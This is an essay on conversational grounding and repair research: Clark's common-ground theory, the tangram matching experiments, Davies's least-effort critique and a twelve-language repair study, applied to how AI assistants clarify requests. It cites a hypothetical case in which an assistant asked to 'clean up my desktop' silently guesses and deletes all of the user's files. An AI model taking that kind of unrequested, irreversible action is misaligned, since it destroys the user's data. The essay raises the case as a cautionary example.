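# Conversational grounding and repair in human dialogue as a model for AI clarification

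## How people establish that they have understood each other

Conversational grounding is the process by which people establish together that the listener has understood what the speaker meant. When noise covers a word or the listener does not recognize a name, people use repair, the practices for dealing with problems of speaking, hearing or understanding. Sociologists and psychologists have described both in detail since the 1970s. Designers of AI assistants now face a version of the same problem, because people word their requests to assistants about as loosely as their requests to one another.

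OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes an example in which a user asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop." This could mean that the user wants the files sorted into folders or the clutter deleted. In the example, the assistant misunderstands the task and deletes all the files.

The assistant could have asked a clarifying question, which settles what the other person meant or wants before going on. Here, it would have asked which of the two the user meant. It could also have stated its assumption ("I'll sort these into folders and delete nothing") and proceeded. In the example, it made a silent guess, acting on one interpretation without asking about it or stating it. OpenAI favours the first two. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions "when appropriate" among its guidelines.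 Most of the difficulty is in deciding when that is. People make the same decision many times in any conversation, usually without noticing, and the most influential account of how they do it comes from Herbert Clark, a psychologist at Stanford, and several co-authors.

### Common ground, and three meanings of "grounding"

Common ground is what the participants in a conversation know, believe and assume together, and take each other to share. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) shows why the last condition matters. Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men have the information, but neither knows that the other has it. If she had emailed them both together, her visit would be common ground, and Fred could ask Barney where they should take her without explaining who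 he meant or why he was asking.

Common ground is hard to define exactly. Many theorists define it as an endless series of beliefs: each person believes the thing, each believes that each believes it, and so on. In *Common Ground*, Clark (2025) calculates that for a group of n people, the first four levels alone amount to n + n² + n³ + n⁴ propositions, which is 30 for two people, 120 for three, and over 11,000 for a guide with nine tourists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects on logical grounds that a standard argument for the series shows only that people would be entitled to each further belief, not that they actually hold it.

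The philosopher David Lewis proposed that two people can have common knowledge through a shared basis, without working through an endless series of thoughts about what the other knows. If they agree aloud to meet at the British Museum at noon, the agreement is that basis. Each knows of it, and it gives each of them reason to believe that the other knows of it and that they are to meet.

Clark also divides common ground by its source. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same community, so two pediatricians who learn each other's profession can immediately presume a shared set of terms and practices. Personal common ground comes from what particular people have experienced together, including their current conversation. Clark thinks chatbots have little of either kind, since they have no biography and share no community with their users beyond that of English speakers. A nuclear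 physicist would therefore be unsure whether a chatbot could discuss quarks, though current models know enough physics to settle that doubt quickly. The lack of shared history seems the more serious handicap when a request concerns one person's files, because a friend who had seen those files accumulate would have some idea which ones mattered most to their owner.

In conversation, grounding is how new material enters common ground. The word has two other established senses in AI. One comes from the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. He asked how the symbols inside a machine can mean anything in themselves, and not only to the people who read them. Harnad imagined a system trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, which would lead it from one unknown string of characters to another and never to the things the words stand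 for. The other sense, which *Grounding for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls "source grounding", is connecting a language model's answers to correct and up-to-date information, usually by identifying credible documents.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that writers often conflate these senses. They distinguish five, and separate the communicative sense from the one about reference to the world. *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (2021) instead argues that building common ground is the broader notion and includes linking text to a knowledge base or an image, as language technologists commonly do. Keeping the senses separate is more useful for the desktop request, because an assistant could connect the word "desktop" to the right folder and cite the right page of the manual for every command it ran without establishing what the user wanted.

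### A question about a car

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) quotes an exchange from a recorded British conversation between speakers it calls Alan and Barbara. Alan asks, "Now, um, do you and your husband have a j- car". After a pause, Barbara asks, "have a car?" Alan says "yeah", and she answers "no".

Clark and Brennan argue that Alan had not yet managed to ask his question when he reached the end of the sentence, although on the usual view of speech he had. He had uttered an interrogative sentence, but Barbara had not understood him, and both of them treated the question as unfinished until she had checked "have a car?" and he had answered "yeah".

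*Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) treats conversation as made up of contributions, each of which two people complete together in two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker puts forward an utterance for the listener to consider, assuming that if she gives strong enough evidence, he can believe she understands. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence that she believes she understands, assuming that once the speaker registers it, he will believe so too.

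Alan's presentation is his whole first utterance, including the "j-", which Barbara has to recognise as not part of his intended sentence. The acceptance phase starts with Barbara's "have a car?" and includes Alan's "yeah". It ends only when Barbara begins her answer and Alan lets that answer stand as an appropriate one. This phase contains a second, smaller contribution, in which Barbara presents "have a car?" and Alan accepts it by replying. Contributions can nest in this way to whatever depth is needed to resolve the trouble.

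What Barbara says also shows how far she has got. At the end of any presentation, or any part of one, a listener may believe she is in one of four states:

- State 0: she did not notice that the speaker said anything.
- State 1: she noticed that he said something, but did not hear it correctly.
- State 2: she heard it correctly, but did not understand what he meant.
- State 3: she understood what he meant.

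Barbara seems to be in state 3 for most of the sentence and in state 2 for its last phrase, so she asks about only that phrase. In another recording that Clark and Schaefer analyse, the listener replies "pardon" to a question about how much time off a man called Norman gets. The listener is in state 1 for the whole question, so the speaker repeats all of it. The type of repair people choose depends partly on how much the listener has caught. The lower states rarely arise when someone types a request to an assistant, because the words arrive intact. The only difficulty with "clean up my desktop" is getting from state 2 to state 3.

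People in conversation try to meet what Clark and Schaefer call the grounding criterion. The contributor and the partners must "mutually believe that the partners have understood what the contributor meant", and the partners must have understood it "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". People do not try to confirm that understanding is perfect, and no one could. Because the belief has to be mutual, when Alan tells Barbara something, she must understand him and he must be able to tell that she does.

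How well people need to understand each other depends on their purpose. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) give the example of a man telling a woman where he lives. She will set a high criterion for understanding him if she has to find the house, and a low one if she is just making conversation at a party. Two people may also hold different criteria in the same conversation. For example, a father teaching his five-year-old a game keeps testing the boy's understanding long after the boy is satisfied with it.

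Listeners also have reasons not to say when they haven't understood. Saying so suggests that the speaker put something badly, or reveals that the listener should already have known it. So listeners tolerate gaps and sometimes pretend to understand, trusting that the conversation will fill the gaps later or that they don't matter much. A nod is therefore evidence that a listener has understood, but it doesn't prove it.

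The same request can call for different amounts of checking, depending on what the assistant will do in response. A rough idea of what the user wants is enough for suggesting folder names, but the assistant needs a more precise one before it deletes files that have no backup.

### Why people look for signs of success

Clark and Schaefer think speakers can't conclude that they have been understood just because they see no sign of trouble. Many theories of discourse take it for granted that speakers do conclude this, which would take less effort than looking for evidence of understanding. In Clark and Schaefer's example, Ann says "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob might hear "She's sleeping", or think Ann means Diane, or think Connie is leaving her husband. He has no reason to object in any of these cases, since as far as he can tell he has understood. Ann and Bob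 then have different beliefs about what is common ground, and whatever they say next will build on that misunderstanding.

People want positive evidence, any sign that the listener has understood. Clark and Brennan describe three common forms. The most obvious is the acknowledgment, such as "uh huh", "yeah", a nod, or a small assessment like "gosh". Someone who says "uh huh" is passing up a chance to start a repair, and so implies that none is necessary. Acknowledgments are very frequent. In one count of face-to-face British conversations that Clark and Schaefer cite, turns of thirty words or more contained an acknowledgment after a median of only nine words.

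The second form is the relevant next turn. When one speaker asks how far it is from Huddersfield to Coventry and the other says about a hundred miles, the reply shows that the hearer saw no need for repair and recognised a question about distance. A reply that does not fit can reveal a misunderstanding. In a comic exchange that Clark and Brennan quote, Miss Dimple asks Chico where she can get a hold of him. He tells her he is very ticklish, and she knows at once that she must rephrase the question. In a recorded conversation, somebody asks who evaluates a property and is told that the surveyor does. The questioner says no, the question was who decides the asking price. This is third-position repair, which a speaker starts after the other's reply has revealed a misunderstanding.

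Continued attention is the most basic evidence of understanding. As long as Barbara keeps looking and listening as expected, Alan has reason to think she is following. If she looks puzzled, turns to somebody else or hangs up the telephone, he has reason to think she no longer is.

Clark and Schaefer use a finer list of five kinds of evidence, ranked roughly from weakest to strongest: continued attention, the relevant next contribution, acknowledgment, demonstration (such as a paraphrase) and verbatim display. In *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*, Traum doubts that verbatim display belongs at the top. He argues that a paraphrase is normally better evidence than a repetition because it shows that the listener has interpreted the words and not just heard them. He seems to be right, at least when the problem is one of meaning. An assistant that answered "You want me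 to clean up your desktop" would not have told the user whether it was going to sort the files or delete them.

Clark and Brennan argue that people can give some kinds of positive evidence of understanding without a separate acknowledgement. This avoids an apparent infinite regress, in which Barbara says "uh huh" to show Alan that she understood him, then needs a sign that he understood her "uh huh", and so on. She can instead show that she understood by continuing to pay attention, which takes no words, or by continuing the conversation with a relevant next turn.

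Clark and Schaefer propose that people expect each piece of evidence that they have understood each other to be weaker than the one it accepts. In one of their recordings, a speaker reads out a book number, "F six two", and the listener repeats it. The speaker accepts the repetition by saying "yes", and the listener accepts the "yes" by moving on to "thanks very much". Clark and Schaefer find that this cycle rarely repeats more than two or three times.

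Traum, who wanted a model that a computer could run, raised three objections. If the evidence keeps getting weaker, it must eventually reach nothing, and the principle gives no way to distinguish cases where little or no evidence will do from cases where none is necessary. Continuing is also ambiguous as evidence, because a speaker who carries on after an "uh huh" might have said the same thing without it. Finally, the two phases can be identified only in hindsight. Someone who hears "Move the boxcar to Corning" cannot know whether the instruction is complete or whether "and load it with oranges" will follow.

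Traum's own model labels each utterance as it occurs, for example as starting a unit, acknowledging one or repairing one, so a system always has a current estimate of what has been grounded. The drawback, which he admits, is that the model treats material as either grounded or not, with no degrees in between. The defects in the account he criticizes are serious for a software specification but matter less for a description of what people do. Traum keeps the main ideas of that description.

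When a listener simply continues the conversation, it can be unclear whether they understood. He offers a test that deserves wider use, which is whether the next utterance would have made sense if the previous one had never occurred. Barbara's "no" would make no sense without Alan's question, so it is strong evidence that she understood it. A remark that would make equal sense either way is weak evidence at best.

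A similar test works when a request has two readings. "Done, your desktop is clean" fits whether the assistant sorted the files or deleted them, so the user can't tell which reading the assistant chose. A list of the new folders and their contents would show that it sorted them. Acting first and showing the result can therefore be a good way of grounding, provided the result shows how the assistant interpreted the request and the user can still undo the action.

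### Whose effort counts

All this checking takes words and time, so people must have some way of limiting it. The traditional answer was a principle of least effort, by which speakers do only as much work as they need to for their listeners to understand them easily. The philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, to be as informative as the exchange requires but no more so, and to be brief, are similar. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs object that such theories treat the speaker like a writer addressing distant readers, solely responsible for finding the right words. If that were so, people would produce what Clark and Brennan call proper utterances, ones the speaker believes the listener will understand readily and fully. Recorded talk is full of improper ones, for three reasons the principle of least effort cannot account for.

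Time pressure is one reason speakers depart from the principle of least effort. A speaker cannot fall silent for half a minute to compose a sentence, so he begins one and repairs it as he goes. He might say "what's his name" until he remembers the name Micky Cohn, or stall at "that tree has, uh, uh" and let his partner supply "tentworms". Speakers also make errors. Alan could have avoided his stumble over "car" by taking more care, as the principle required.

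The third is ignorance of the listener, which more care would not have fixed. One speaker, trying to pick out an abstract figure for a partner, called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?" The speaker could not know in advance whether the partner would recognize the figure from that description, and used a rising tone to ask.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs instead proposed the principle of least collaborative effort, which says that participants try to minimise their combined work from the start of a contribution until they mutually accept it. A rough utterance and a quick correction often take the pair less work than a flawless utterance would have taken the speaker, as with Alan's question, which took four short turns in all.

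The principle also explains why speakers prefer to correct their own mistakes rather than leave them to the listener. A correction by the listener generally takes extra turns, and the speaker still has to agree to it. The effort involved also depends on the medium. Saying "okay" takes almost no effort face to face, but it is a clumsy interruption when two people are typing.

A weakness of the principle of least collaborative effort is that there is no common unit for measuring a speaker's effort in phrasing something and a listener's effort in working out what the speaker meant. Clark and Schaefer concede that the best division of the work depends partly on accidents of the situation. The principle still makes predictions that the older one does not, above all that speakers will offer descriptions they believe are inadequate and rely on the listener to help finish them.

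Somebody who types "clean up my desktop" is making a short, incomplete request. It would be good enough for a colleague, who would look at the screen and ask, "The old screenshots as well?" An assistant that guesses silently saves that one turn, but if the guess is wrong, the user has to notice the mistake, explain it and recover the files. This adds to the total effort that the user and the assistant are trying to keep low. Asking about each file in turn would also add to it.

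## Matching abstract figures: how two people settle on a name

The main evidence for the principle of least collaborative effort comes from an experiment in which pairs of students had to describe shapes with no names. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs adapted the task from the psychologists Robert Krauss and Sam Glucksberg, and many researchers have reused it since, recently with language models as partners.

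Two students sat at tables with an opaque screen between them. Both had the same 12 cards, each showing a tangram, a black silhouette made from the seven pieces of a Chinese puzzle. One student, the director, had his cards in a fixed order, in two rows of six. The other, the matcher, had hers in a random order and had to rearrange them to match his. They could talk as much as they liked, but the director had to work through the positions in sequence. When the students finished, the experimenters told them about any mismatches, shuffled both sets and had them start again, for six trials in all.

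Eight pairs of Stanford undergraduates took part, and the six trials took about 25 minutes. The pairs placed 576 figures in total and got only 2% wrong, so accuracy hardly varied. But directors went from an average of 41 words and 3.7 turns per figure on the first trial to 8 words and about one turn on the sixth. Most of the drop came between the first and second trials.

The exchanges also became simpler. In what Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs call a basic exchange, the director says which figure goes in a position, the matcher says "okay", and they move on. The table shows the percentage of figure placements that took only a basic exchange and the percentage that took more.

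| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 | Trial 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic exchange | 18 | 55 | 75 | 80 | 88 | 84 |
| Matcher asks for more description | 36 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Matcher adds a detail and asks the director to confirm it | 37 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Matcher offers a different description | 10 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Further checking after one partner has accepted | 35 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 |

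### From a description to a name

On the first trial, one director told his partner that a figure "looks like a person who's ice skating", except with two arms sticking out in front. On the second he called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?", and on the third he said nearly the same thing as a statement. On the fourth and fifth he gave its position and called it "the ice skater", and on the sixth he said only those three words. He needed only one turn on each trial, while most pairs needed more to reach agreement.

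The change from "a person" to "the ice skater" matters as much as the change in length. On the first trial, directors always described the figures, as if the matcher might not know them. On later trials, they used a definite phrase such as "the rabbit" in 89% of their opening utterances. Both students knew from the start that their sets were identical, so the director could have said "the one that looks like a skater" immediately. In a pilot study with pictures of six common animals, many directors did use definite phrases on the first trial, such as "the zebra".

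The pairs in the tangram task had no agreed way of seeing the figures. In different conversations, people described the same figure as an ice skater, a ballerina, a person leaning left with a tail, and a person with a leg sticking out behind. Before a director could use any of these as a name, he had to find out whether his partner could see the figure that way too.

Pairs strongly preferred saying what a figure looked like to describing its geometry. On the first trial they did both for 42% of the figures. Usually the director gave the likeness first ("a candle that's burning") and then listed diamonds and columns to help the matcher find the card. By the sixth trial, 77% of references relied on the likeness alone. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs suggest that a likeness takes less joint work because the listener can use it to see the whole figure and then work out what the parts are. With a list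 of shapes, she has to put the figure together herself.

Once pairs had a likeness for a figure, they shortened it. An angel flying away with two arms became "the angel", and "the graduate at the podium" became "the graduate". Sometimes they kept only a peripheral detail, as when "the guy in a sleeping bag" became "sleeping bag".

Sometimes the matcher supplied the name. One director described a person carrying something that looked like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked whether he meant the guy "pointing to the left again", and he agreed enthusiastically. On the next trial he used her description instead of his own.

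### Why a rough description can cost less

Directors could start with less than a full description in several ways. They could give it in instalments. One said "the one with the triangle to the right" and waited for an "okay" before adding that a square was connected to it. They could also use a provisional phrase, which they found inadequate and immediately expanded. One director said a figure "doesn't look like anything", then added that it was kind of like a tree. They could use rising intonation to mark a phrase as a trial, as one did with the skater's two arms. A director who stalled could let the matcher finish, as when one got as far as "number 12 is, uh" and his partner supplied "chair".

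The partner can also tell from these forms what to do next. The director waits after an instalment for her to confirm that she is following, but he carries on after a provisional phrase, so she can wait.

The experiment offers stronger evidence for some of these devices than for others. Provisional phrases fell from 17% of opening references on the second trial to 6% on the sixth, while plain phrases spoken without a break rose from 52% to 72%. But instalments never exceeded 1%, and Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs found only five clear cases of a matcher supplying an opening phrase. They could not count trial phrases because directors also ended items with the rising intonation people use when reading out a list. Most of the support for the rarer forms therefore comes from recordings of other conversations.

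Starting with a rough description makes sense because the matcher knows what she is missing and the director does not. In one exchange, the director described a guy reading, with his book held to the left. The matcher asked, "kind of standing up?", he said "yeah", and she placed the card. Her four-word question let him confirm exactly the detail she wanted. To make it unnecessary, he would have had to guess that detail or describe the posture, the legs, the direction of the head and anything else that might matter.

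Matchers did much of this narrowing down. When one director said "person putting a shoe on", his partner repeated "Putting a shoe on?", and the director added that the figure faced left and seemed to be sitting down. A bare "What?" would have left him to work out what was wrong.

Rough descriptions carried little risk in this task because the matcher could reply within a second or so and could correct a wrong guess by moving the card again at any time before the pair finished. Where replies are slow or mistakes are permanent, a more careful first description may well take less work overall.

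### What made the descriptions shorter

Some of the shortening has a simpler explanation. A description only has to distinguish a figure from the others not yet placed. There are twelve candidates at the first position and only one at the last, which directors sometimes did not mention. Any theory based on information alone therefore predicts that descriptions will get shorter from the first position to the twelfth, and they did.

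But the descriptions shortened less steeply on later trials. Directors used 4.6 fewer words with each position on the first trial, 1.0 fewer on the second and 0.4 fewer on the sixth. The number of candidates doesn't explain this change, because it falls in the same way on every trial. On the collaborative account, the pair had by then agreed on a description for each figure, and they used it regardless of how many cards were left.

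The comparison is slightly biased against the information account, since a director who averages eight words cannot drop 4.6 of them at every position. But the decline also flattens in proportional terms. If the decline within each trial was roughly linear, directors went from about 66 words to 16 on the first trial, a fall of three quarters, and from about 10 words to 6 on the sixth, a fall of a little over two fifths.

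Practice is another possible explanation. By the twelfth figure of the first trial, a pair had already described eleven others and had probably become better at it. A director might also shorten his descriptions because he remembered his own earlier ones. Earlier experiments by Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer make it unlikely that memory explains everything. In 1964 they found that people shortened repeated descriptions only if the listener could talk back, and in 1966 that people shortened them less when speaking into a tape recorder. Someone speaking into a recorder remembers his own words just as well, but he cannot know whether anyone has accepted them.

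### Hearing every word without taking part

In 1989, Michael Schober and Clark tested whether the words alone are enough for a listener to identify the figures as well as the matcher does. Overhearers listened to the matching conversations and tried to identify the figures, but could not speak. They were less accurate than the matchers, though those who heard a game from the beginning did better than those who joined at the third round.

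Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) list this result among the confirmations of the collaborative theory, and the theory explains it well. A director and matcher move on when the matcher is satisfied. If she can already see a standing reader in the figure, she doesn't ask about it, and an overhearer who can't see it has no way to ask. Latecomers may also hear "sleeping bag" without having heard the earlier description of the guy inside it.

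Overhearers still performed far above chance, so the names are not a private code. Even when Clark and Schaefer asked pairs in 1987 to disguise what they meant, overhearers could often work out the target. Murfitt and McAllister found in 2001 that outsiders did better when they heard the descriptions in their original order than in reverse, presumably because the early, longer versions explain the later ones. Someone with the full record can therefore recover much of what a pair has established, but only a participant can stop the conversation when they get lost.

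People can also use what they see to judge whether a partner understands. In *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, Clark and Krych (2004) videotaped directors telling builders how to assemble ten Lego models. Some directors could see the builder's workspace, others could not, and a third group recorded their instructions on audiotape. Pairs were much slower when the director could not see the workspace. Clark and Krych argue that speakers watch their listeners for signs of understanding and change their sentences midway in response. For example, a director who sees a builder reach for the wrong brick can tell there is a problem before either of them mentions it.

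### Agreements between particular partners

In 1996, Susan Brennan and Clark named the kind of agreement the tangram pairs had reached a "conceptual pact", meaning a temporary agreement between two people to think of an object in a particular way. They used the idea to argue against "ahistorical" accounts, which hold that speakers choose their words based only on the present situation. Suppose two people have been calling a shoe "the loafer" to distinguish it from a sneaker and a boot, and someone then takes the other shoes away. An ahistorical account predicts that they will switch to "the shoe", since that is now enough to identify it. If they have a pact, they may well keep saying "the loafer".

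Repeating a term is weak evidence for a pact, however. *When conceptual pacts are broken* distinguishes two reasons why partners converge on the same expressions. The listener may have learned to associate the object with the word, whoever says it, or she may treat the word as something she and this partner have agreed on. Only the association should carry over to a new partner, who never made the agreement. The experiment found that listeners' understanding of an expression depended partly on who used it.

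Psychologists still disagree about how strong these effects are and what causes them. Pacts can also spread through a community as people talk to one partner after another, so that a name one pair came up with gradually becomes one that strangers expect each other to know. But at least at first, a newcomer is at a disadvantage. If a user and an assistant had agreed that "the old stuff" meant last year's screenshots, the user would be relying on a pact when using that phrase, and the assistant would be in the newcomer's position in a new session with no record of that conversation.

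### Joint effort or individual effort

The linguist Bethan Davies accepts that people in these experiments save effort, but doubts that they do so jointly. In *Least collaborative effort or least individual effort*, she argues that each person tries to reduce their own work, sometimes by giving more of it to their partner. She objects that Clark's principle looks good partly because it is compared with an idealised version of least effort. She also points out that a short utterance isn't necessarily easy to produce.

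Davies (2006) points out in *Testing Dialogue Principles in Task-Oriented Dialogues* that nobody has measured the total effort of a tangram pair. She therefore offers a different reading of the rough descriptions, in which the director avoids the work of composing a perfect description and leaves some of it to the matcher. The fall from 41 words to 8 counts only the directors' words, which supports her complaint about measurement. But the matchers' questions and suggestions also became much rarer over the six trials, so it's hard to argue that directors later saved effort by shifting it to the matchers. Her reading is most plausible for the first trial, when matchers did a lot of the work.

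Davies makes a similar argument about a 1995 experiment by Schober, in which the two partners sometimes viewed the same display from different sides. Over time, directors stopped describing things from the matcher's viewpoint and chose descriptions that worked from either side. Schober saw this as a fair way to share the work. Davies replies that it also spared the director from having to imagine the matcher's view.

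The two sides also disagree about an experiment that Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs ran in 1986. Pairs had to work out a route through a city from maps on which half the squares were blank. Some participants were told to learn the route well enough to direct a driver, which gave them a high grounding criterion. Others had a low criterion because they only had to estimate how long the drive would take. Pairs with two high-criterion members talked longest, but their maps were no more accurate than those of pairs with two low-criterion members. Mixed pairs did worse than either, and their high-criterion members did especially badly.

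Wilkes-Gibbs thought that the more committed partners had been flexible and adapted to the other person's needs. Davies asks why they then performed so poorly. She suspects that they reduced their effort as soon as they met a partner who was making less, while the less committed partners kept theirs low. Her reading of the mixed pairs seems more natural, although it doesn't explain why the more committed partners gave up so readily on a task they had reason to do well.

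Davies ran her own test on the HCRC Map Task Corpus, a set of recorded conversations in which one person describes a route and another draws it. Their maps share about eight of eleven landmarks, so each person has information the other needs. A speaker can ask "Do you have a burnt cottage?" before giving an instruction that relies on the cottage. Skipping the question saves a turn but risks a longer repair if the cottage is missing from the partner's map.

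Davies coded 32 of these conversations, about four hours of speech from 16 people. She scored each contribution by the effort its type requires, from a minimal reply up to starting a new part of the task. She also marked places where someone should have checked something or introduced a landmark but didn't. These omissions were associated with errors in the drawn route, but greater overall effort was not associated with fewer errors. In later conversations, people made fewer omissions and drew better routes, though their effort did not measurably decrease. They checked about as often as before, but at better moments.

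Davies concludes that the results favour least individual effort. *Principles we talk by* (2007), which compares the two principles on the same corpus, reaches the same conclusion and adds that speakers who save themselves effort can harm both the conversation and the task.

The evidence is weaker than that verdict suggests. One of her main findings is that pairs did better when both partners used a similar share of high-effort contributions, but she derives this prediction from both principles, so the finding doesn't support one over the other. The strength of the relationship is also uncertain, because the 2006 paper prints the same coefficient, 0.820, for this test and a different one.

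The finding that effort did not fall over time is weaker evidence against Clark than it looks. As Davies acknowledges, the map conversations repeat the form of a task but not its content, unlike the tangram trials. A speaker who described the same route twice did so to a different partner each time, so the pair had no earlier agreements to reuse. Her effort scores also depend on a judgement about how hard each kind of contribution is, so they don't solve the measurement problem she identified in Clark's work.

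The follow-up checks in the tangram experiment are hard to explain if the director was only trying to save himself effort. On the first trial, one partner or the other kept checking after an acceptance in 35% of placements. In one case the director asked, "You've got that one, right?" even though the matcher had already said "okay" and he could have moved on. Someone who thinks speakers minimize only their own effort can reply that he was protecting himself, since an error would count against him too.

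That answer also shows why the matching task is poorly suited to settling the dispute. When a mistake hurts both people, minimising one's own work over the whole task leads to nearly the same behaviour as minimising the joint work. The principles make different predictions when one person can save a little effort and leave the other to deal with the consequences. Wilkes-Gibbs's mixed pairs come closer to that situation, and Davies's argument is stronger there.

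### Starting from one's own point of view

Other researchers have studied whether people consider their partner's perspective much at all. For example, a listener might see three candles and know that the smallest is hidden from the speaker, who asks for "the small candle". If the listener used common ground from the start, she would consider only the two candles they can both see and choose the smaller one, but if she began from her own view, she would first think of the hidden one.

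Boaz Keysar and colleagues argued in 2000 that people begin by interpreting speech from their own perspective. Their work was among the first on this question to use the visual-world method, which tracks where listeners look as they hear a sentence. Barr et al. (2025), in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension*, write that those early studies suggested that understanding was fundamentally egocentric, and that listeners could use common ground afterwards to monitor and correct an interpretation but did not have to. Researchers also dispute how far speakers adjust their words to what a particular listener knows.

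Later studies challenged the egocentric account. Barr et al. say it is widely accepted that common ground shapes how people speak and understand, but that its role in moment-by-moment comprehension is still controversial. Researchers disagree about whether it narrows the possible interpretations from the beginning or only helps to repair a poor first choice.

If Keysar and his colleagues are right, this weakens the idea that speakers and listeners routinely begin by working out what they share. It affects the account of the tangram conversations less, because a pair can reach agreement without either person starting from the other's viewpoint. A director can say what the figure looks like to him, and the matcher can object if it doesn't look that way to her. People who start from their own viewpoint would need the checking that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs recorded even more.

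But they would not always check when they needed to. Like Bob when he misunderstood "She's leaving", the listener who reaches for the hidden candle has no reason to ask, because she has found a small candle.

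## Asking for repair in twelve languages

A listener who picks the wrong candle without realizing it has no reason to ask for clarification. A listener who does notice a problem can raise it in several ways, and her choice affects how much work each person has to do next. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) gave the first systematic account of repair in English, based on tapes of everyday talk.

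They wrote about "repair" rather than "correction" because people often repair things that aren't wrong and leave mistakes alone. For example, a speaker may stop to search for a friend's name without having made an error. When an Avon saleswoman told a customer that one perfume "is the newest fragrances", she carried on without correcting herself, and the customer said "uh huh".

Schegloff and colleagues call whatever a repair addresses the trouble source. They also separate starting a repair from completing it, because one person may point out a problem that the other then fixes. This gives four combinations:

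| Who starts the repair | Who completes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Speaker | A woman mentions the people who were going "this year I mean this quarter". |
| Listener | Speaker | Dan says that Al is here today. Roger asks "He is?" and Dan changes his answer to "Well he was." |
| Speaker | Listener | A man can't think of Mr Watts's first name, and his listener supplies "Dan Watts". |
| Listener | Listener | A student says her group was "playing around" in the gym. Her friend says "fooling around", and she agrees. |

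Repairs can also fail. Roger once asked what the others thought of something, Ken said "Hm?", and Roger told him to forget it.

Speakers get the first chance to repair what they say, either mid-sentence or in the short gap afterwards. The listener can start a repair in the next turn, and the speaker can then correct a misunderstanding in the turn after that, which is called third-position repair. For example, when a caller asked which ones were closed and the other person started pointing out shelters, she explained that she meant the roads. Schegloff's *Repair after Next Turn* calls this the last defence of shared understanding that the structure of conversation provides. It works well when the misunderstanding has led only to pointing, but it's not much help when an AI assistant has already deleted someone's files.

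### Letting speakers correct themselves

Speakers correct themselves far more often than other people correct them, partly because speakers get the first chance and usually finish the repair before anyone else talks. Schegloff and colleagues call this a preference for self-correction, meaning a pattern in how people take turns rather than a personal desire.

Listeners also hold back from correcting speakers. In a game of water tag, a boy called Steven counted "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten". Susan let him reach ten before asking, "Eleven? eight, nine, ten?" He repeated the mistake, and said "seven" only after Nancy asked "Eleven?" Either girl could have said "seven" herself. When Ken mentioned a waiter, Al asked "Wait-er?" and left him to say "Waitress, sorry". Listeners often wait a little beyond the end of the sentence, which gives the speaker one more chance to correct it.

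Schegloff and colleagues suggest that direct corrections are rare because someone who understands a sentence well enough to correct it can usually reply to it, and does so instead. When listeners do correct, they tend to soften it with a joke, a question or a phrase such as "I think", as when one man identified a bird call as "Quail, I think". Parents seem to correct their children more freely, which may be part of how children learn to monitor their own speech.

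But it's hard to know what a silent listener is doing. In a case from *Abdicated Other Correction*, Clara makes a mistake while criticising Bess's driving. Bess says nothing until Clara has corrected herself, then repeats the correction approvingly. She seems to have been waiting for Clara to spot the error, but she may just have been angry about the criticism.

### The twelve-language study

The early findings came mostly from English, although *The Preference for Self-Correction in a Tai Conversational Corpus* (Moerman, 1977) reported a close match in three Tai dialects. Many scholars still expected people in different cultures to clarify things differently. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) tested that expectation on a much larger scale. It covered only other-initiated repair, in which the listener signals a problem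 and the original speaker usually fixes it.

The team filmed families and friends talking in Cha'palaa, Dutch, English, Icelandic, Italian, Lao, Mandarin, Murrinh-Patha, Russian, Siwu, Yélî Dnye and Argentine Sign Language. The languages come from eight families on five continents, though five of the twelve are Indo-European. People were often eating, cooking or playing games as they talked, so the researchers could see what happened when a listener was distracted. The team took ten-minute segments from as many conversations as possible, for a total of about four hours per language.

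Speakers of twelve languages asked for repair 2,053 times in 48.5 hours of talk, or about once every 1.4 minutes. After one request, the next separate one came within 4.13 minutes 95% of the time.

For each case, the researchers coded the wording of the listener's signal, its place in the conversation and conditions such as noise or a listener busy with something else. They developed the coding scheme together and tested their consistency on a shared set of English examples. They kept only the variables on which coders agreed at least 75% of the time, or which scored at least 0.66 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. These thresholds are fairly modest, and agreement on English examples is weaker evidence of how reliably one specialist coded Siwu or Yélî Dnye.

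Cases from the same recording or from related languages are not independent, and the statistical models accounted for this. Otherwise, a habit that Dutch and Icelandic inherited from a common ancestor would have counted as two separate pieces of evidence.

### Three ways to ask

Three formats accounted for most cases in every language, and for 92% on average. With an open request, such as "huh?", the listener signals a problem without saying where it is. With a restricted request, such as "who?", the listener asks about one part of what the speaker said. With an offer, such as "you mean Joe?", the listener proposes an interpretation for the speaker to confirm. Most of the remaining cases combined these formats.

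Suppose a woman asks a colleague, "Can you take the blue folder to Joe before lunch?" and a passing lorry drowns out the name. If he says "Huh?", he only has to say one syllable, but she can't tell whether he missed a word or the entire sentence, so she will probably repeat all ten words. If he says "Who?", she knows he caught the rest and can just answer "Joe". If he says "You mean Joe?", he has to work out the likely name and say three words, but she only has to say "yeah". A wrong guess needn't add much work, since she can just reply "No, Joe".

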